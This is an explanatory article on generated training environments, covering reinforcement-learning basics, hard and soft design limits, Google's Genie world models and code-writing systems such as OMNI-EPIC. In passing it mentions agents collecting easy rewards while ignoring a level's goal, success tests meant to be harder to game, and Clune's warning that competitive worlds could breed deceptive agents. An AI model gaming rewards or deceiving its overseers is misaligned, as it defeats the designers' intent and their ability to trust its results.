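# Generative world models as self-produced training environments

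## What is a generated training environment, and what limits does a designer set?

A generated training environment is a simulated world that an AI model produces and in which an AI system learns by acting. For decades people built such worlds by hand, such as mazes, driving courses and furnished flats. Models now do part of this work. A world model, which has learned to predict what follows from an action, can produce a neural world, a playable scene rendered frame by frame without a game engine, as Google DeepMind's Genie models do. A language model can instead produce a code-written environment, a program that a computer runs, as in the system OMNI-EPIC. Some systems mix the two. In *AgentGarten* (2026), a game engine tracks where everything is and applies the rules, while a neural network draws what the agent sees.

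Researchers want to generate worlds mostly because they need more of them, with more variety. *SimWorld Studio* (2026), which describes a language-model agent that builds 3D worlds in the Unreal game engine, notes that hand-made collections of scenes cost a lot to build and do not change after release. Programs that assemble scenes from templates produce far more of them, but only scenes the templates allow. Researchers would like to remove this limit, but it also gives designers control, because deciding what a world contains determines, to a fair degree, what an agent can learn there. When a model builds the worlds, the designer loses some of that control.

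### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. For example, a household robot might learn to put dishes away in a simulated flat. The robot's control system is the agent, and the environment is whatever receives the agent's actions and responds to them. At each step, the agent gets an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action, such as closing the gripper. The environment then returns the next observation and a reward, a number that might be 1 when a plate reaches the cupboard and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. An episode is one run from a starting position to a stopping point, after which the environment resets.

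At first the policy is more or less random, and the agent finds rewarding actions only by chance. Over many episodes, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average return. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, writes the return as a sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a plate that reaches the cupboard a hundred steps late counts for about 0.37 as much as one shelved at once. The agents in *AgentGarten* improve differently, by reviewing each round of play and writing playbooks that later agents inherit.

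The curriculum is the order and frequency with which the agent meets different environments and tasks. It matters because agents eventually stop learning from a static environment, a point Samvelyan describes as a "learning wall". Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of fixed datasets in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. Material far above the learner's level makes training unstable, and material below it soon stops producing any gain.

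An agent can interact with its environment through a very limited interface. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent for 3D video games that receives 720p video frames and instructions in ordinary language. It acts through 96 keyboard keys, mouse clicks and mouse movements, and has no access to the game's internal variables. Any system that supplies frames and accepts these inputs can therefore replace the game, and the team also ran the agent in photorealistic worlds that Genie 3 generated in real time.

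### The environment in symbols

Formally, an environment consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition rule P and a distribution over starting states. The transition rule gives P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. To make a task, the designer adds a reward function R, which assigns a number to what happens. The same flat can then be used for many tasks, such as putting dishes away, finding the keys or reaching the front door.

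Published definitions set slightly different boundaries for the environment. Li and colleagues use a *partially observable Markov decision process*, as do Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Both put the reward inside the environment and leave the starting states implicit. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees an observation rather than the state itself. For example, a mug behind a closed cupboard door is part of the state of the flat but doesn't appear in the camera image. The policy therefore has to work from the history of observations and actions.

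Dennis and colleagues also formalize the unfinished environment. The designer supplies a world with a set of free parameters, Θ, and an algorithm sets their values. In a navigation world, the parameters might be the positions of the obstacles. Each setting yields one complete environment, and the transition rule takes the setting as an extra input. The algorithm therefore chooses from a family of environments that the designer has defined.

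### What a designer can limit

Most of the limits that a designer can set correspond to some part of this definition.

| What the designer limits | Place in the definition | For the household robot |
|---|---|---|
| What the world may contain | the states S | rooms, furniture and crockery |
| How the world behaves | the transition rule P | walls stay solid, dropped glasses break |
| Which actions exist | the actions A | wheels and one gripper, with a cap on force |
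| What earns reward | the reward function R | points for shelved plates, a deduction for breakages |
| How hard it gets | the starting states and the curriculum | one room at first, never more than ten |
| How long an episode lasts | the step at which the environment resets | 1,000 steps |
| What the program can reach outside itself | none | no network and no other files |

The last row differs from the others because the mathematics doesn't describe the computer an environment runs on, so a definition can be complete and still leave this limit unset. This matters in practice for generators. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) suggested giving an environment generator access to the internet so that it could build tasks from real images, videos and textbooks. The coding agent in *SimWorld Studio* has a fixed list of building tools and an "escape hatch" (the paper's term) that runs arbitrary Python code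 inside the game engine.

The limits in the reward row may also be unreliable. A designer who wants the robot to drive slowly can remove high speeds from the set of actions, or can leave them in and deduct points for using them. With a deduction, the robot can still speed, and doing so may raise its total score if it earns enough points for plates. Rewards also shape an agent's character in ways the designer did not plan. Clune warned that a competitive simulated world could favour violent or deceptive agents because those traits help them survive, and that a researcher might create such incentives without noticing.

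### Hard limits and soft limits

Suppose the designer wants to train the household robot only in worlds without people, perhaps so that it learns about people only in a later stage, under human supervision. This is easy in a hand-built simulator, where the programmers model floors, cupboards and plates and never write a person object. No action of the robot and no rearrangement of the furniture can then lead to a state with a person in it, because S has no such state. This is a hard limit, meaning a restriction that the environment has no means of breaking. It holds however long training runs, and nobody has to watch for breaches. But it covers only what the programmers left out, so a photograph on a simulated wall could still show the robot a face.

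Household simulators can include people, so leaving them out is a choice. *Habitat 3.0* (2023) presents a simulator that puts simulated humanoids and robots in the same indoor scenes, where the robots learned to follow a humanoid safely and divide tidying work with it. A designer could set the number of humanoids in such a simulator to zero, but that limit would stay hard only as long as nothing in the training process could change the setting.

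A soft limit makes a breach unlikely but not impossible. If the designer types "a house with nobody in it" into a generator trained on videos of houses, a person is less likely to appear. Even if a person appears in only one episode in 10,000, a training run of a million episodes will include about a hundred breaches.

In robotics, *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) divides the same distinction more finely, into three levels of safety: the system satisfies a constraint with certainty, satisfies it with some probability p, or is only encouraged to satisfy it, for instance by a penalty. A probabilistic constraint with p = 1 is hard, and all weaker constraints are soft.

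*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as a car crash, and accepts soft ones during exploration in simulation. It reasons that hard guarantees on a robot's behaviour need accurate models and make the robot overcautious. This advice does not fit the rule against people well. Leaving an object out of a hand-built simulator takes no effort, and because the rule exists to keep something out of the robot's experience, a breach in simulation defeats it as much as one in a real kitchen. A single breach in ten thousand episodes probably changes a policy very little, though, unless that episode has an unusually high reward.

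### Three degrees of self-production

Generated environments differ in how much the learner influences their creation. At the lowest level, a fixed generator makes the worlds without any information about the learner, which *SimWorld Studio* calls running "open-loop". Dennis and colleagues express the learner's influence through an environment policy, Λ, a function that takes the agent's current policy and returns a distribution over settings of the free parameters. Domain randomization, a common technique, draws the settings uniformly at random regardless of what the agent can do, so Λ returns the same distribution for every agent.

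At the next degree, the generator receives the learner's results, so Λ's output depends on the agent. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains a second network to choose settings in which the learner does worse than a rival agent. Newer systems use a language model as the generator. In *SimWorld Studio*, the coding agent's instructions for the next batch of worlds include the learner's success rates. *Agent-World* (2026) adds a diagnosis step, in which one agent ranks the environments where the learner is weak and writes guidelines for new tasks that target the missing skills.

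A generator can adapt to the learner without having a wider range of worlds to choose from. PAIRED responds to the learner throughout training, but it can only choose settings from Θ. If Θ contains only obstacle positions, PAIRED will never add a person to the world, whatever the learner's results. The learner's influence on the choice of worlds therefore varies separately from the range of worlds available.

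In the highest degree, the learner generates its own environments. In an early and partial case, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside an environment generated by its own world model, then transferred the policy back to the actual environment. The case is partial because the world model predicted the next scene rather than designing a lesson. Systems that use separate models from one family fall somewhere between the second degree and this one. In *SIMA 2*, for example, the agent is a version of Google's Gemini model, and other Gemini models propose its tasks and score its attempts.

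### Two proposals, 1990 and 2019

The idea of training an agent on predicted futures goes back to Schmidhuber (1990). *An on-line algorithm for dynamic reinforcement learning and planning in reactive environments* proposed learning a differentiable model of the environment, including future rewards, and using it for both learning and planning. Because the model is differentiable, one can calculate how a slight change in an action would change the outcome, which is not possible with the real world.

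Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* describes the mechanism, which uses two neural networks, a controller that acts and a model that predicts the controller's next inputs. Some of those inputs are "pain" and "pleasure" units, whose desired values never change. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual inputs. It adjusts the controller's weights to reduce the squared difference between desired and actual pain and pleasure, using the model's predictions to find the direction of each change. The model has to predict all the inputs, not only pain and pleasure, because an action leads to pain through its effects on the rest of the environment.

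This was not yet a generated training environment in the full sense, because in the version where both networks learn at once, the controller still acts in the outside world at every step. Sutton's Dyna architectures, from the same year, came closer by alternating between the world and a learned model of it. Schmidhuber also saw that the model could be wrong, or could forget one part of the world while learning another. The controller could also settle into repeating one action, so that the model never learns the effects of the others. In an experiment with a pole balanced on a moving cart, the average run lasted about 25 time steps before learning, and some runs passed 1,000 within a few hundred trials. The best results came from a "perfect model", which consisted of equations written by people.

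Clune and colleagues built POET, an algorithm that invents obstacle courses for a simulated walking robot and keeps those that are neither too hard nor too easy for its current agents. The courses varied in the roughness of the ground, the width of the gaps and the height of the tree stumps. They could never include a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess, because no setting of the parameters described one. Soon afterwards, in 2019, Clune proposed an encoding that could express any possible learning environment. He called such an encoding "Darwin Complete" because it would include all the environments that made evolution on Earth successful.

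The candidate was a neural network. Recurrent networks are Turing complete, meaning they can in principle carry out any computation, so one could output anything from labelled images to a 3D world with sound, touch and smell. Clune imagined a single generator that receives random noise, and possibly a record of the agent's experience and progress, and produces new challenges endlessly. Turing completeness implies that suitable weights for such a generator exist, but Clune acknowledged that training might not find them. The evidence at the time was modest. One network had generated training images for a classifier of handwritten digits, and the classifier learned from them four times faster than from real ones, even though a person would not recognise them as digits.

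Clune worried that such an expressive generator might leave too many worlds to search. One proposed remedy was to confine all the worlds to a physics simulator based on the laws of our own universe, which would narrow the search and make the agents' skills more relevant to us and easier to understand. But the space of all possible environments also includes every flat with a person in it, and a limit on how things move would not by itself exclude those flats.

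## How does a model trained on video produce a world to act in?

*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of about 11 billion parameters trained on recordings of people playing video games. Given a single picture, the network produces a scene that a player can move around in. It is a partial version of an idea that Clune, a co-author, had proposed five years earlier: a neural network that could output any learning environment.

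A world model has to learn what follows from an action, so it needs data on both the action and its result. Video is plentiful, but it shows only the result. A recording of a platform game, in which a character runs and jumps between ledges, shows the character leaping over a pit but not which button the player pressed. Earlier world models learned from recordings that included the actions, which are costly to collect. Video generators learned from clips with text descriptions, which let a user request a whole clip but not steer it frame by frame. Genie learned frame-by-frame control from video alone.

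Bruce and colleagues searched public internet video for keywords about platform games and cut the results into 55 million 16-second clips. They kept the best 6.8 million, about 30,000 hours. The footage was coarse, at 160 by 90 pixels and ten frames per second.

### Tokens, hidden actions and the next frame

Genie has three parts: a video tokenizer, a latent action model and a dynamics model. The tokenizer compresses the video. Its encoder divides each frame into patches of 4 by 4 pixels and represents each patch by a token, one of 1,024 codes learned during training, so a frame becomes about 920 tokens. A decoder turns the tokens back into pixels, and training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the rebuilt video resembles the original. The rest of the system can then handle video much as a language model handles text, as a sequence of symbols from a fixed vocabulary.

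Even so, 16 frames amount to nearly 15,000 tokens. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, or about 217 million pairs here. Genie's transformers alternate between comparing tokens within one frame and comparing tokens at the same position in different frames, which reduces the number of pairs to about 14 million. The main part of the computation then grows in proportion to the number of frames rather than to its square. This matters because the number of frames the model can take into account is, in effect, its memory.

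The latent action model provides a substitute for the button presses missing from the video. During training, its encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and outputs a code for what changed between them. A decoder then has to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. This works because the code is too small to contain the whole next frame. Bruce and colleagues allowed only eight values, or three bits, whereas the tokens of a single frame take up about 9,200 bits. The decoder can infer most of the next frame from the earlier ones, since ledges and background hardly change, so the code reduces the error most by encoding what the decoder can't infer, such as whether the character is about to jump.

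The eight codes, or latent actions, come to represent whatever change the earlier frames do not predict. In footage of platform games, that is mostly what the player's character does, but nothing in this procedure refers to a player, so the codes might represent something else if the camera is shaky.

The dynamics model is by far the largest part, with 10.1 billion parameters. It predicts the tokens of the next frame from the tokens of earlier frames and the latent actions. Bruce and colleagues trained it by hiding at least half of the tokens at random and having the network fill them in.

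### One key press

Suppose a player starts Genie with a hand-drawn sketch of a figure on a ledge. Bruce and colleagues tried sketches, among other kinds of picture.

1. The tokenizer converts the sketch into about 920 tokens.
2. The player presses one of eight buttons, say number 3. The program looks up the code that the latent action model learned for number 3. It needs nothing else from that model, which has no further role after training.
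3. The dynamics model receives the sketch's tokens and the code. It starts with the next frame blank and fills in its tokens over 25 passes, choosing among likely tokens at random.
4. The tokenizer's decoder turns the new tokens into a picture, in which the figure stands slightly further to the right.
5. The new tokens join the history, and the player presses another button.

The buttons have no labels, so the player learns what each one does by pressing it. Bruce and colleagues compare this to learning the buttons on a new controller, and report that each button kept its meaning across different pictures. The third step involves chance, so pressing the same button on the same sketch can produce different pictures.

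To check that the latent actions had an effect, the team inferred them from a real clip and regenerated the clip twice, once with those actions and once with random ones. By the fourth frame, the version with the inferred actions was 1.91 decibels closer to the real clip than the random version, on a standard measure of image similarity. A difference of zero would have meant that the actions had no effect. The difference fell to 1.33 when the latent action model worked from tokens instead of raw pixels, probably because the tokenizer discards some information about movement.

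The researchers ran a second test to check whether latent actions correspond to real ones. They used the latent action model to label videos of expert play in CoinRun, a platform game that the model had almost certainly not seen in training, and trained a policy to predict the expert's next latent action. They then used a small set of recordings with real button presses to map the latent actions to real ones. With 200 such samples, the policy solved as many levels as one trained entirely on real actions. This is good evidence that the latent actions have consistent meanings. But the policy learned from videos of CoinRun and played the actual game, so the result isn't evidence about learning inside a generated world.

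The first Genie was hardly usable for training agents. It generated about one frame per second, so a second of play, which consisted of ten frames, took around ten seconds to produce. Its memory held 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play. If the figure walked right for two seconds and turned back, the model no longer had any frames of its starting point and had to generate something new. Bruce and colleagues acknowledge that the model could "hallucinate unrealistic futures".

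### Genie 2: three dimensions and real keys

Genie 2 followed in December 2024 and moved from flat platform games to 3D worlds. The player starts from one image, usually made by an image generator, and then uses a keyboard and mouse (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024). The model has to work out what each key should control, so that an arrow key moves a robot and not the trees around it. The Genie 2 post mentions a large video dataset but doesn't explain how the team matched key presses to the footage.

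Genie 2 uses the same loop but produces each frame by diffusion. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a compressed frame remains, which a decoder converts into pixels. To make the controls more reliable, the team used classifier-free guidance. In its usual form, it compares the model's predictions with and without the key press and exaggerates the difference.

Genie 2 could also redraw places that had gone out of view. The team tested this by instructing SIMA, the predecessor of SIMA 2, to turn around or walk behind a house. Parker-Holder and colleagues state that worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, although most of their examples last 10 to 20 seconds. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025), however, puts Genie 2's memory at about 10 seconds. Engadget, in *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, gives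 the resolution as 360p and reports that scenes often went wrong well before the 60-second limit. Only a smaller version of Genie 2, with worse image quality, ran in real time.

The team also published some failures. In one, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing. In another, a character on a snowy slope does parkour instead of snowboarding. Neither would happen in a conventional game unless a programmer had added it.

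### Genie 3: real time, and events by text

Genie 3 (August 2025) made the loop fast enough for live use. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that the model generates 720p video at 24 frames per second, which leaves about 42 milliseconds for each frame. They also report that its worlds, which start from a text description, stay largely consistent for a few minutes. Its visual memory reaches back as far as a minute, or 1,440 frames, compared with 16 frames for the first Genie.

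A long memory is hard to combine with speed because the history grows with every frame, and the model must consult the relevant part several times a second. Each frame also becomes input for later ones, so a small mistake in the shape of a tree can carry forward and grow. Other techniques avoid this by building an explicit 3D model of the scene and showing it from different angles. Genie 3 has no such model. It generates the path ahead as the player moves, according to Google's *Project Genie*. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe its consistency as emergent, meaning it arose from training without anyone building it in.

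Genie 3 also introduced what Google calls promptable world events. While a world is running, a user can type an instruction that changes the weather or adds a new object or character. Parker-Holder and Fruchter suggest using these events to give agents practice with unexpected situations. In effect, the text becomes an extra input to the transition rule, so the next frame depends on the history, the agent's action and the text. In the household robot example, a user could add a person to the flat at any moment.

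The agent has far less influence over the world than text prompts do. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list a limited action space among the model's weaknesses and note that the agent doesn't necessarily carry out the events that text can produce. In their trial with SIMA, the agent sent navigation commands. A robot could practise finding the kitchen this way, but it would have trouble practising how hard to grip a wet glass, because navigation commands don't control grip force.

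Despite these limits, Google has trained SIMA 2 in Genie 3's worlds, and Waymo (2026) built a driving simulator on the model. A world in the public version lasted 60 seconds, according to Engadget's *Project Genie adds Google Street View integration*. Google raised the limit to three minutes in November 2026, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026).

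### Genie 4: other models around the loop

Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. At first only selected testers could use it (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). On 18 November Google opened it to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). The model generates sound, including characters' speech, along with the picture. Users can change the scene with text as it runs, for example by moving the camera or adding a character.

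The more important change for a training environment is that Genie 4 now runs with other models. According to the model's official page, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, Gemini Omni "anchors simulations in real-world appearance and behavior", while other Gemini models help keep the simulation coherent. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) identifies one of these as Gemini 3.8 Flash, a guiding agent that monitors the frames as they arrive, plans the steps of an event and checks whether each step has happened.

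One of Google's sample prompts shows why a guiding model might help. It asks for a robot arm to trigger tiny electric sparks by dispensing liquid into a laboratory plate. A model that only continues the video could produce the sparks before the liquid, or omit them. A guiding model can delay the sparks until the liquid has reached the plate. Google's page describes each role in only a sentence or so and omits the architecture, so it is hard to tell how much of Genie 4's coherence comes from the world model and how much from the models that guide it.

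In a robotics experiment, Google used another model, Gemini 4 Argon, to write a detailed plan for a task. Genie 4 received the steps as text captions while it rendered the scene. Popular AI describes one result, a humanoid robot playing checkers. Google calls this an "infinite playground for robotics simulations", but a robot would need a different kind of simulation to practise movement. Given a caption in which the robot picks up a piece, Genie 4 will tend to draw that action whether or not any real controller could make the robot's fingers perform it. The setup may be more useful for practising plans than movements.

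| | Genie 1 | Genie 2 | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2024 | December 2024 | August 2025 | October 2026 |
| Resolution | 160 × 90 | 360p | 720p | no figure |
| Frames per second | about 1 | real time only at lower quality | 24 | no figure |
| Length of a session | no figure | up to 1 minute, mostly 10–20 seconds | a few minutes | around 1 minute |
| Visual memory | 16 frames | about 10 seconds | up to 1 minute | no figure |
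| Player's inputs | 8 latent actions | keyboard and mouse | navigation and text | keyboard, mouse and text |

Google's page for Genie 4 doesn't list a resolution or frame rate, and the only duration it lists is shorter than Genie 3's. Google has evidently not prioritized longer sessions. In a minute, an agent can cross a room and open a door, but it can't clear a table.

Google lists several of the same weaknesses for Genie 4 as for Genie 3. Interactions among several independent agents are still difficult to model. The model doesn't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, and legible text often appears only if the user's description includes it, so a robot could not count on reading the label on a jar. Google now also lists the accuracy of the sound. It no longer lists the limited range of actions, but the range may still be limited, since people in Google's recordings use the keyboard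 and mouse to move and control the camera, and use text to steer the scene.

### What a game engine has that Genie lacks

A game engine, the software behind a conventional video game or simulator, keeps a record of every object. At each step it updates the record according to rules, then draws a picture of the result. The Genie models go from one picture to the next without a record that a designer could read or edit.

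Popular AI illustrates the difference between an engine and a neural world with a locked door. When a player walks away, an engine keeps the fact that the door is locked in memory until something changes it. The same problem arises when the household robot shuts a mug in a cupboard. An engine stores the mug's position, so the mug will still be there an hour later. In a neural world, the closest thing to a stored state is the recent history of frames. The model learns roughly P(o′ | h, a), the probability of the next observation o′ given the recent history h and the action a. Once the mug has dropped out of h, it can affect later observations only if something still in h bears a trace of it. Otherwise, when the robot reopens the cupboard, the model generates whatever a cupboard is likely to contain, which may not include the mug.

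A neural world can change without cause even within the span of its memory. Google acknowledges that visual details and object permanence in Genie 4 can drift, more noticeably in longer simulations, after several complex text edits or when the user moves around a scene. Popular AI collected examples that viewers had spotted in Google's own demonstrations. A castle tower turns from square to round, and a second castle appears during a flight on a dragon. In a third clip, a motorcyclist gains a helmet, although Google's published prompt specifies that he wears none. If the viewers are right, drift can undo something the user explicitly asked for, which matters to designers who write limits as prompts.

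These are casual observations of shortened clips, and they don't give a failure rate. Popular AI also warns against concluding that Genie 4 has no internal representation of space, since the public evidence can't settle that. It proposes more informative tests, such as repeatedly putting an object behind a wall, going away and coming back, and counting the failures. An engine would pass this test every time, barring bugs.

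In a game engine, walls are solid because a programmer wrote a collision rule, which developers can read or change. In a world generated by a model trained on video, walls are solid to the extent that the model has learned from its training videos that things rarely pass through them. The model contains no written collision rule for a designer to find and edit.

Learned rules have the advantage, however, that nobody has to write them. Bruce and colleagues trained a smaller Genie on videos of robot arms, and it learned how a bag of crisps deforms when a gripper squeezes it, which is tedious to program by hand. Parker-Holder and Fruchter argue that worlds drawn frame by frame are far more dynamic than those built on an explicit 3D model. But video can look plausible without the physics being correct. A watermelon might burst convincingly in a clip even if the force is wrong. Popular AI notes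 that Google's launch examples came without a benchmark that compares predicted movements with measured ones.

The Genie models also have no built-in reward. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that Genie 3 is "not aware of the agent's goal" and only simulates what follows from the agent's actions. They add that this is true of any environment, but if the reward counts as part of the environment, Genie 3 supplies only part of one, and someone has to add the task and the scoring. An engine makes this easy, because a line of code can read the engine's record and add a point whenever a plate enters the cupboard. Genie 3 provides only pictures, so the designer usually needs a second model to judge the frames, as in SIMA 2.

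The same problem is worse when deciding whether a task is finished. Suppose the robot's task ends when all four plates are in the cupboard and the door is shut. An engine can check both conditions exactly. In a neural world, once the door is shut, a judge has to rely on earlier frames to tell whether the plates went in, and it could misread them, as any judge could. But if the door opens later and only three plates are there, no record can show whether the robot mislaid one or the model failed to redraw it. The closest thing to a completion test in Genie 4 is Gemini 3.8 Flash's checks on the steps of an event, which also depend on what the frames show.

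## How do language models write environments as code?

In a code-written environment, a line of code checks whether four plates are in the cupboard, as in a hand-built simulator, but a language model wrote that line. The model usually writes a script for an existing engine, which handles the physics. The script sets out the objects to create, how they move, what earns reward and when an episode ends.

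### One cycle of OMNI-EPIC

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that invents tasks for a simulated robot, writes a program for each task and trains the robot in it. The system is a step towards the Darwin-complete generator that Clune, a co-author, proposed in 2019. The robot is a model of R2D2 from *Star Wars* that can drive forwards or backwards, turn left or right, jump or do nothing. It receives small camera images and the positions and speeds of its joints.

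In one task, the robot must cross a rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps and moving segments. The cycle for this task had six steps.

1. The system keeps an archive of past tasks, each stored as an English description and a program. It picks one at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it. Here they included a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, and agents had already learned to cross both.
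2. A language model reads the retrieved tasks, including any that agents failed, and describes a new one in English. The prompt asks for a task that is interesting and that the agent can learn.
3. A language model turns the description into Python code. One function puts the robot at the start of the bridge, another moves the robot and the segments at each step, a third pays out reward for progress, and a fourth ends the episode if the robot falls. A further function, `get_success`, tests whether the robot reached the far side. If the code fails to run, the system returns the error message to the model, up to five times, and then drops the task.
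4. A language model compares the task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. This catches repeats, because the model that proposed the task saw only a few of the others.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm, DreamerV3, trains the robot. It starts from the policy for the most similar solved task, in this case the bridge with moving segments.
6. `get_success` decides the outcome. The robot crossed the bridge, so the task entered the archive as learned. After a failure, the language model revises the program, perhaps by simplifying the world or changing the reward, and the robot tries again. If it keeps failing, the task enters the archive as a failure and influences later proposals.

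The reward guides the agent's training, and the success test checks whether the agent completed the task. If the task is to run forward, the agent might get a reward for speed at every step, so that it has something to improve from the beginning, while the test only checks how far the robot got. Faldor and colleagues expect the test to be harder to game, because the agent doesn't train on it.

### What OMNI-EPIC produced

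Faldor and colleagues first ran the system for 200 iterations without training any agents, assuming that an agent would solve every task. None of the three starting tasks had moving objects, but the system soon produced moving platforms, buttons, levers and a construction site with a bulldozer to avoid. In one task the robot searches a two-storey building for a person, whom the description represents as a metre-tall box. A designer who wanted no people in the training worlds would have to decide whether the box counts as one. This run is evidence of the language model's inventiveness, but it can't show whether agents would learn anything from the tasks.

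Five shorter runs included training. In the run the paper describes in most detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the interest filter rejected 1. The failures affected which tasks the system generated next. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. After it failed on rough terrain with obstacles, the system produced a similar course with fewer obstacles.

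The labels in the archive are only as accurate as the success tests. When 50 people judged whether agents had completed their tasks, they agreed with `get_success` 72.7% of the time. The system may therefore have built some new tasks on skills the agent lacked, or avoided skills it had.

The team also compared the full system with two other versions, one without an archive and one without a notion of interestingness. The full system produced significantly more varied tasks, measured by how widely their descriptions and code spread across a map of similarity. It also produced more tasks that were new, learnable and interesting. This second result is weaker evidence, because a language model decided what was interesting, much as the system's own filter does. Neither result measures whether the agents became more capable in general. The system trained a separate specialist for each task, and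 the paper offers no evidence that a specialist could do any other task.

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that OMNI-EPIC is not Darwin-complete, because it writes code only for PyBullet, a physics simulator. They propose letting the model write any code, including code that downloads, modifies or creates simulators.

### Dreaming in Code: many worlds for one game

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses generated code to train a single agent to play Craftax, a difficult game. Two of the three researchers had earlier worked on OMNI-EPIC. In Craftax, a player gathers materials, makes tools, finds food and fights through the floors of a dungeon. Many achievements depend on earlier ones; for example, a player needs iron armour to survive for long underground, and needs a series of tools to make the armour. Agents trained on the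 ordinary game improve quickly and then level off.

A language model, Qwen3-235B, writes practice levels for the agent. Each level is a Python program that sets up the map, the creatures and the player's equipment, and names the achievements that count as success. It can also change a dozen numbers in the game's rules, such as how much damage monsters do. The researchers wrote four levels to start the process. In one, the player has a wooden sword, a zombie is four to eight tiles away, and health recovers five times faster than usual. The game's underlying logic stays fixed. The researchers tell the model in its prompt that it can't, for instance, rewrite the code to make zombies fly.

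The system uses the agent's progress to choose an existing level to build on. A level qualifies if the agent solves it at least half the time and solves any levels already derived from it less than a quarter of the time. The system favours candidates with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. This value is largest when p is 0.5. The language model then receives the chosen level's description, the agent's results on it and the agent's success rate for every achievement in the full game. It writes a description of the next level, and a second call turns that description into code.

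For example, level 112 provided extra materials and ready-built workstations to help the agent make iron armour. Once the agent could do this, the model wrote level 143, which removed the help and added to the goal. The average success rate on the practice levels stayed near 0.5 throughout training, so the levels apparently became harder about as fast as the agent improved.

This feedback depends on the agent attempting the level's goal. Craftax gives easy rewards for things like eating and collecting wood, and an agent could collect those and ignore the goal. The language model would then receive a low success rate and wrongly treat the level as too hard. Mitsides and colleagues therefore added a bonus for reaching the goal, B = max(d, 2R), where R is the agent's recent average return in the full game and d is the minimum bonus. The bonus grows with the agent's ability, so the goal remains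 worth more than the easy rewards.

The researchers trained every agent for two billion steps and tested it on 1,024 unseen Craftax worlds. They compared their method with ordinary training, with domain randomization and with two methods that select levels based on the agent's results. All the methods used the same kind of agent, but the two selection methods could choose only the terrain layout.

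| Version | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Earlier levels chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (80 billion parameters) | 45.88 |
| Smaller language model (30 billion parameters) | 44.38 |
| Language model sets only the goal | 42.82 |
| Best competing method (ordinary training) | 41.59 |
| No earlier level and no results in the prompt | 41.12 |

The full method outperforms ordinary training by about 17%, and by more on skills that depend on many others. The agent made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best competing method, and defeated a gnome warrior in 15%, which no competing method did.

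The table shows that when the language model could write any level but had no information about the agent, its levels were no better than the ordinary game. When it had that information but could set only the goal, the gain was small. The method seems to need both a wide choice of levels and information about the agent. But the version without information also had no earlier level to build on, so the experiment can't separate the value of the agent's results from the value of working step by step.

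The comparison also gives both methods the same number of steps, but not the same amount of time. On the same hardware, the full method took about 32 hours and ordinary training took about 9, largely because the computer has to recompile the simulation whenever new levels are added. Ordinary training might have closed some of the performance gap with another 23 hours, although it had levelled off on the hardest skills.

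### Terminals, tools and websites

Many of the newer code-written environments are for language model agents. These agents type commands, call software tools or click through web pages, so a program can reproduce their surroundings much more completely than it can reproduce a physical space such as a kitchen. In their survey, Li and colleagues distinguish three sources of these environments. Some pipelines take existing tasks, such as bug reports from software projects, and wrap them in code. Others build simplified copies of real systems. A third group starts from little more than a topic, which gives the generator the most freedom but also means that more of its output has to be verified.

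Two systems in the survey start from very little input. One, *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-5 to generate 1,000 environments for tool-using agents, with ten tasks each. It starts with the names of 100 popular websites and expands them into scenarios such as an online shop. For each scenario, the model lists things a user might want to do, designs a database to support them, and fills it with invented records. It then writes the tools that read and change the database, and code that compares the database before and after an attempt. In the formal terms introduced earlier, the database supplies the states S, the tool calls are the actions A, and the code behind the tools is the transition rule P. An average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, and costs about 57 cents to generate.

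Wang and colleagues trained three small Qwen3 models on 526 of these environments. The middle one, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, a test of function calling, and from 6.7% to 11.2% on MCP-Universe, which uses real online services. On a test of customer-service conversations, it improved from 26.4% to 33.5%, but training on a rival collection of 191 environments gave 39.4%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the rival collection's source material overlapped with that test. Training the smallest model on just ten environments made it much worse, probably because it learned the peculiarities of those ten.

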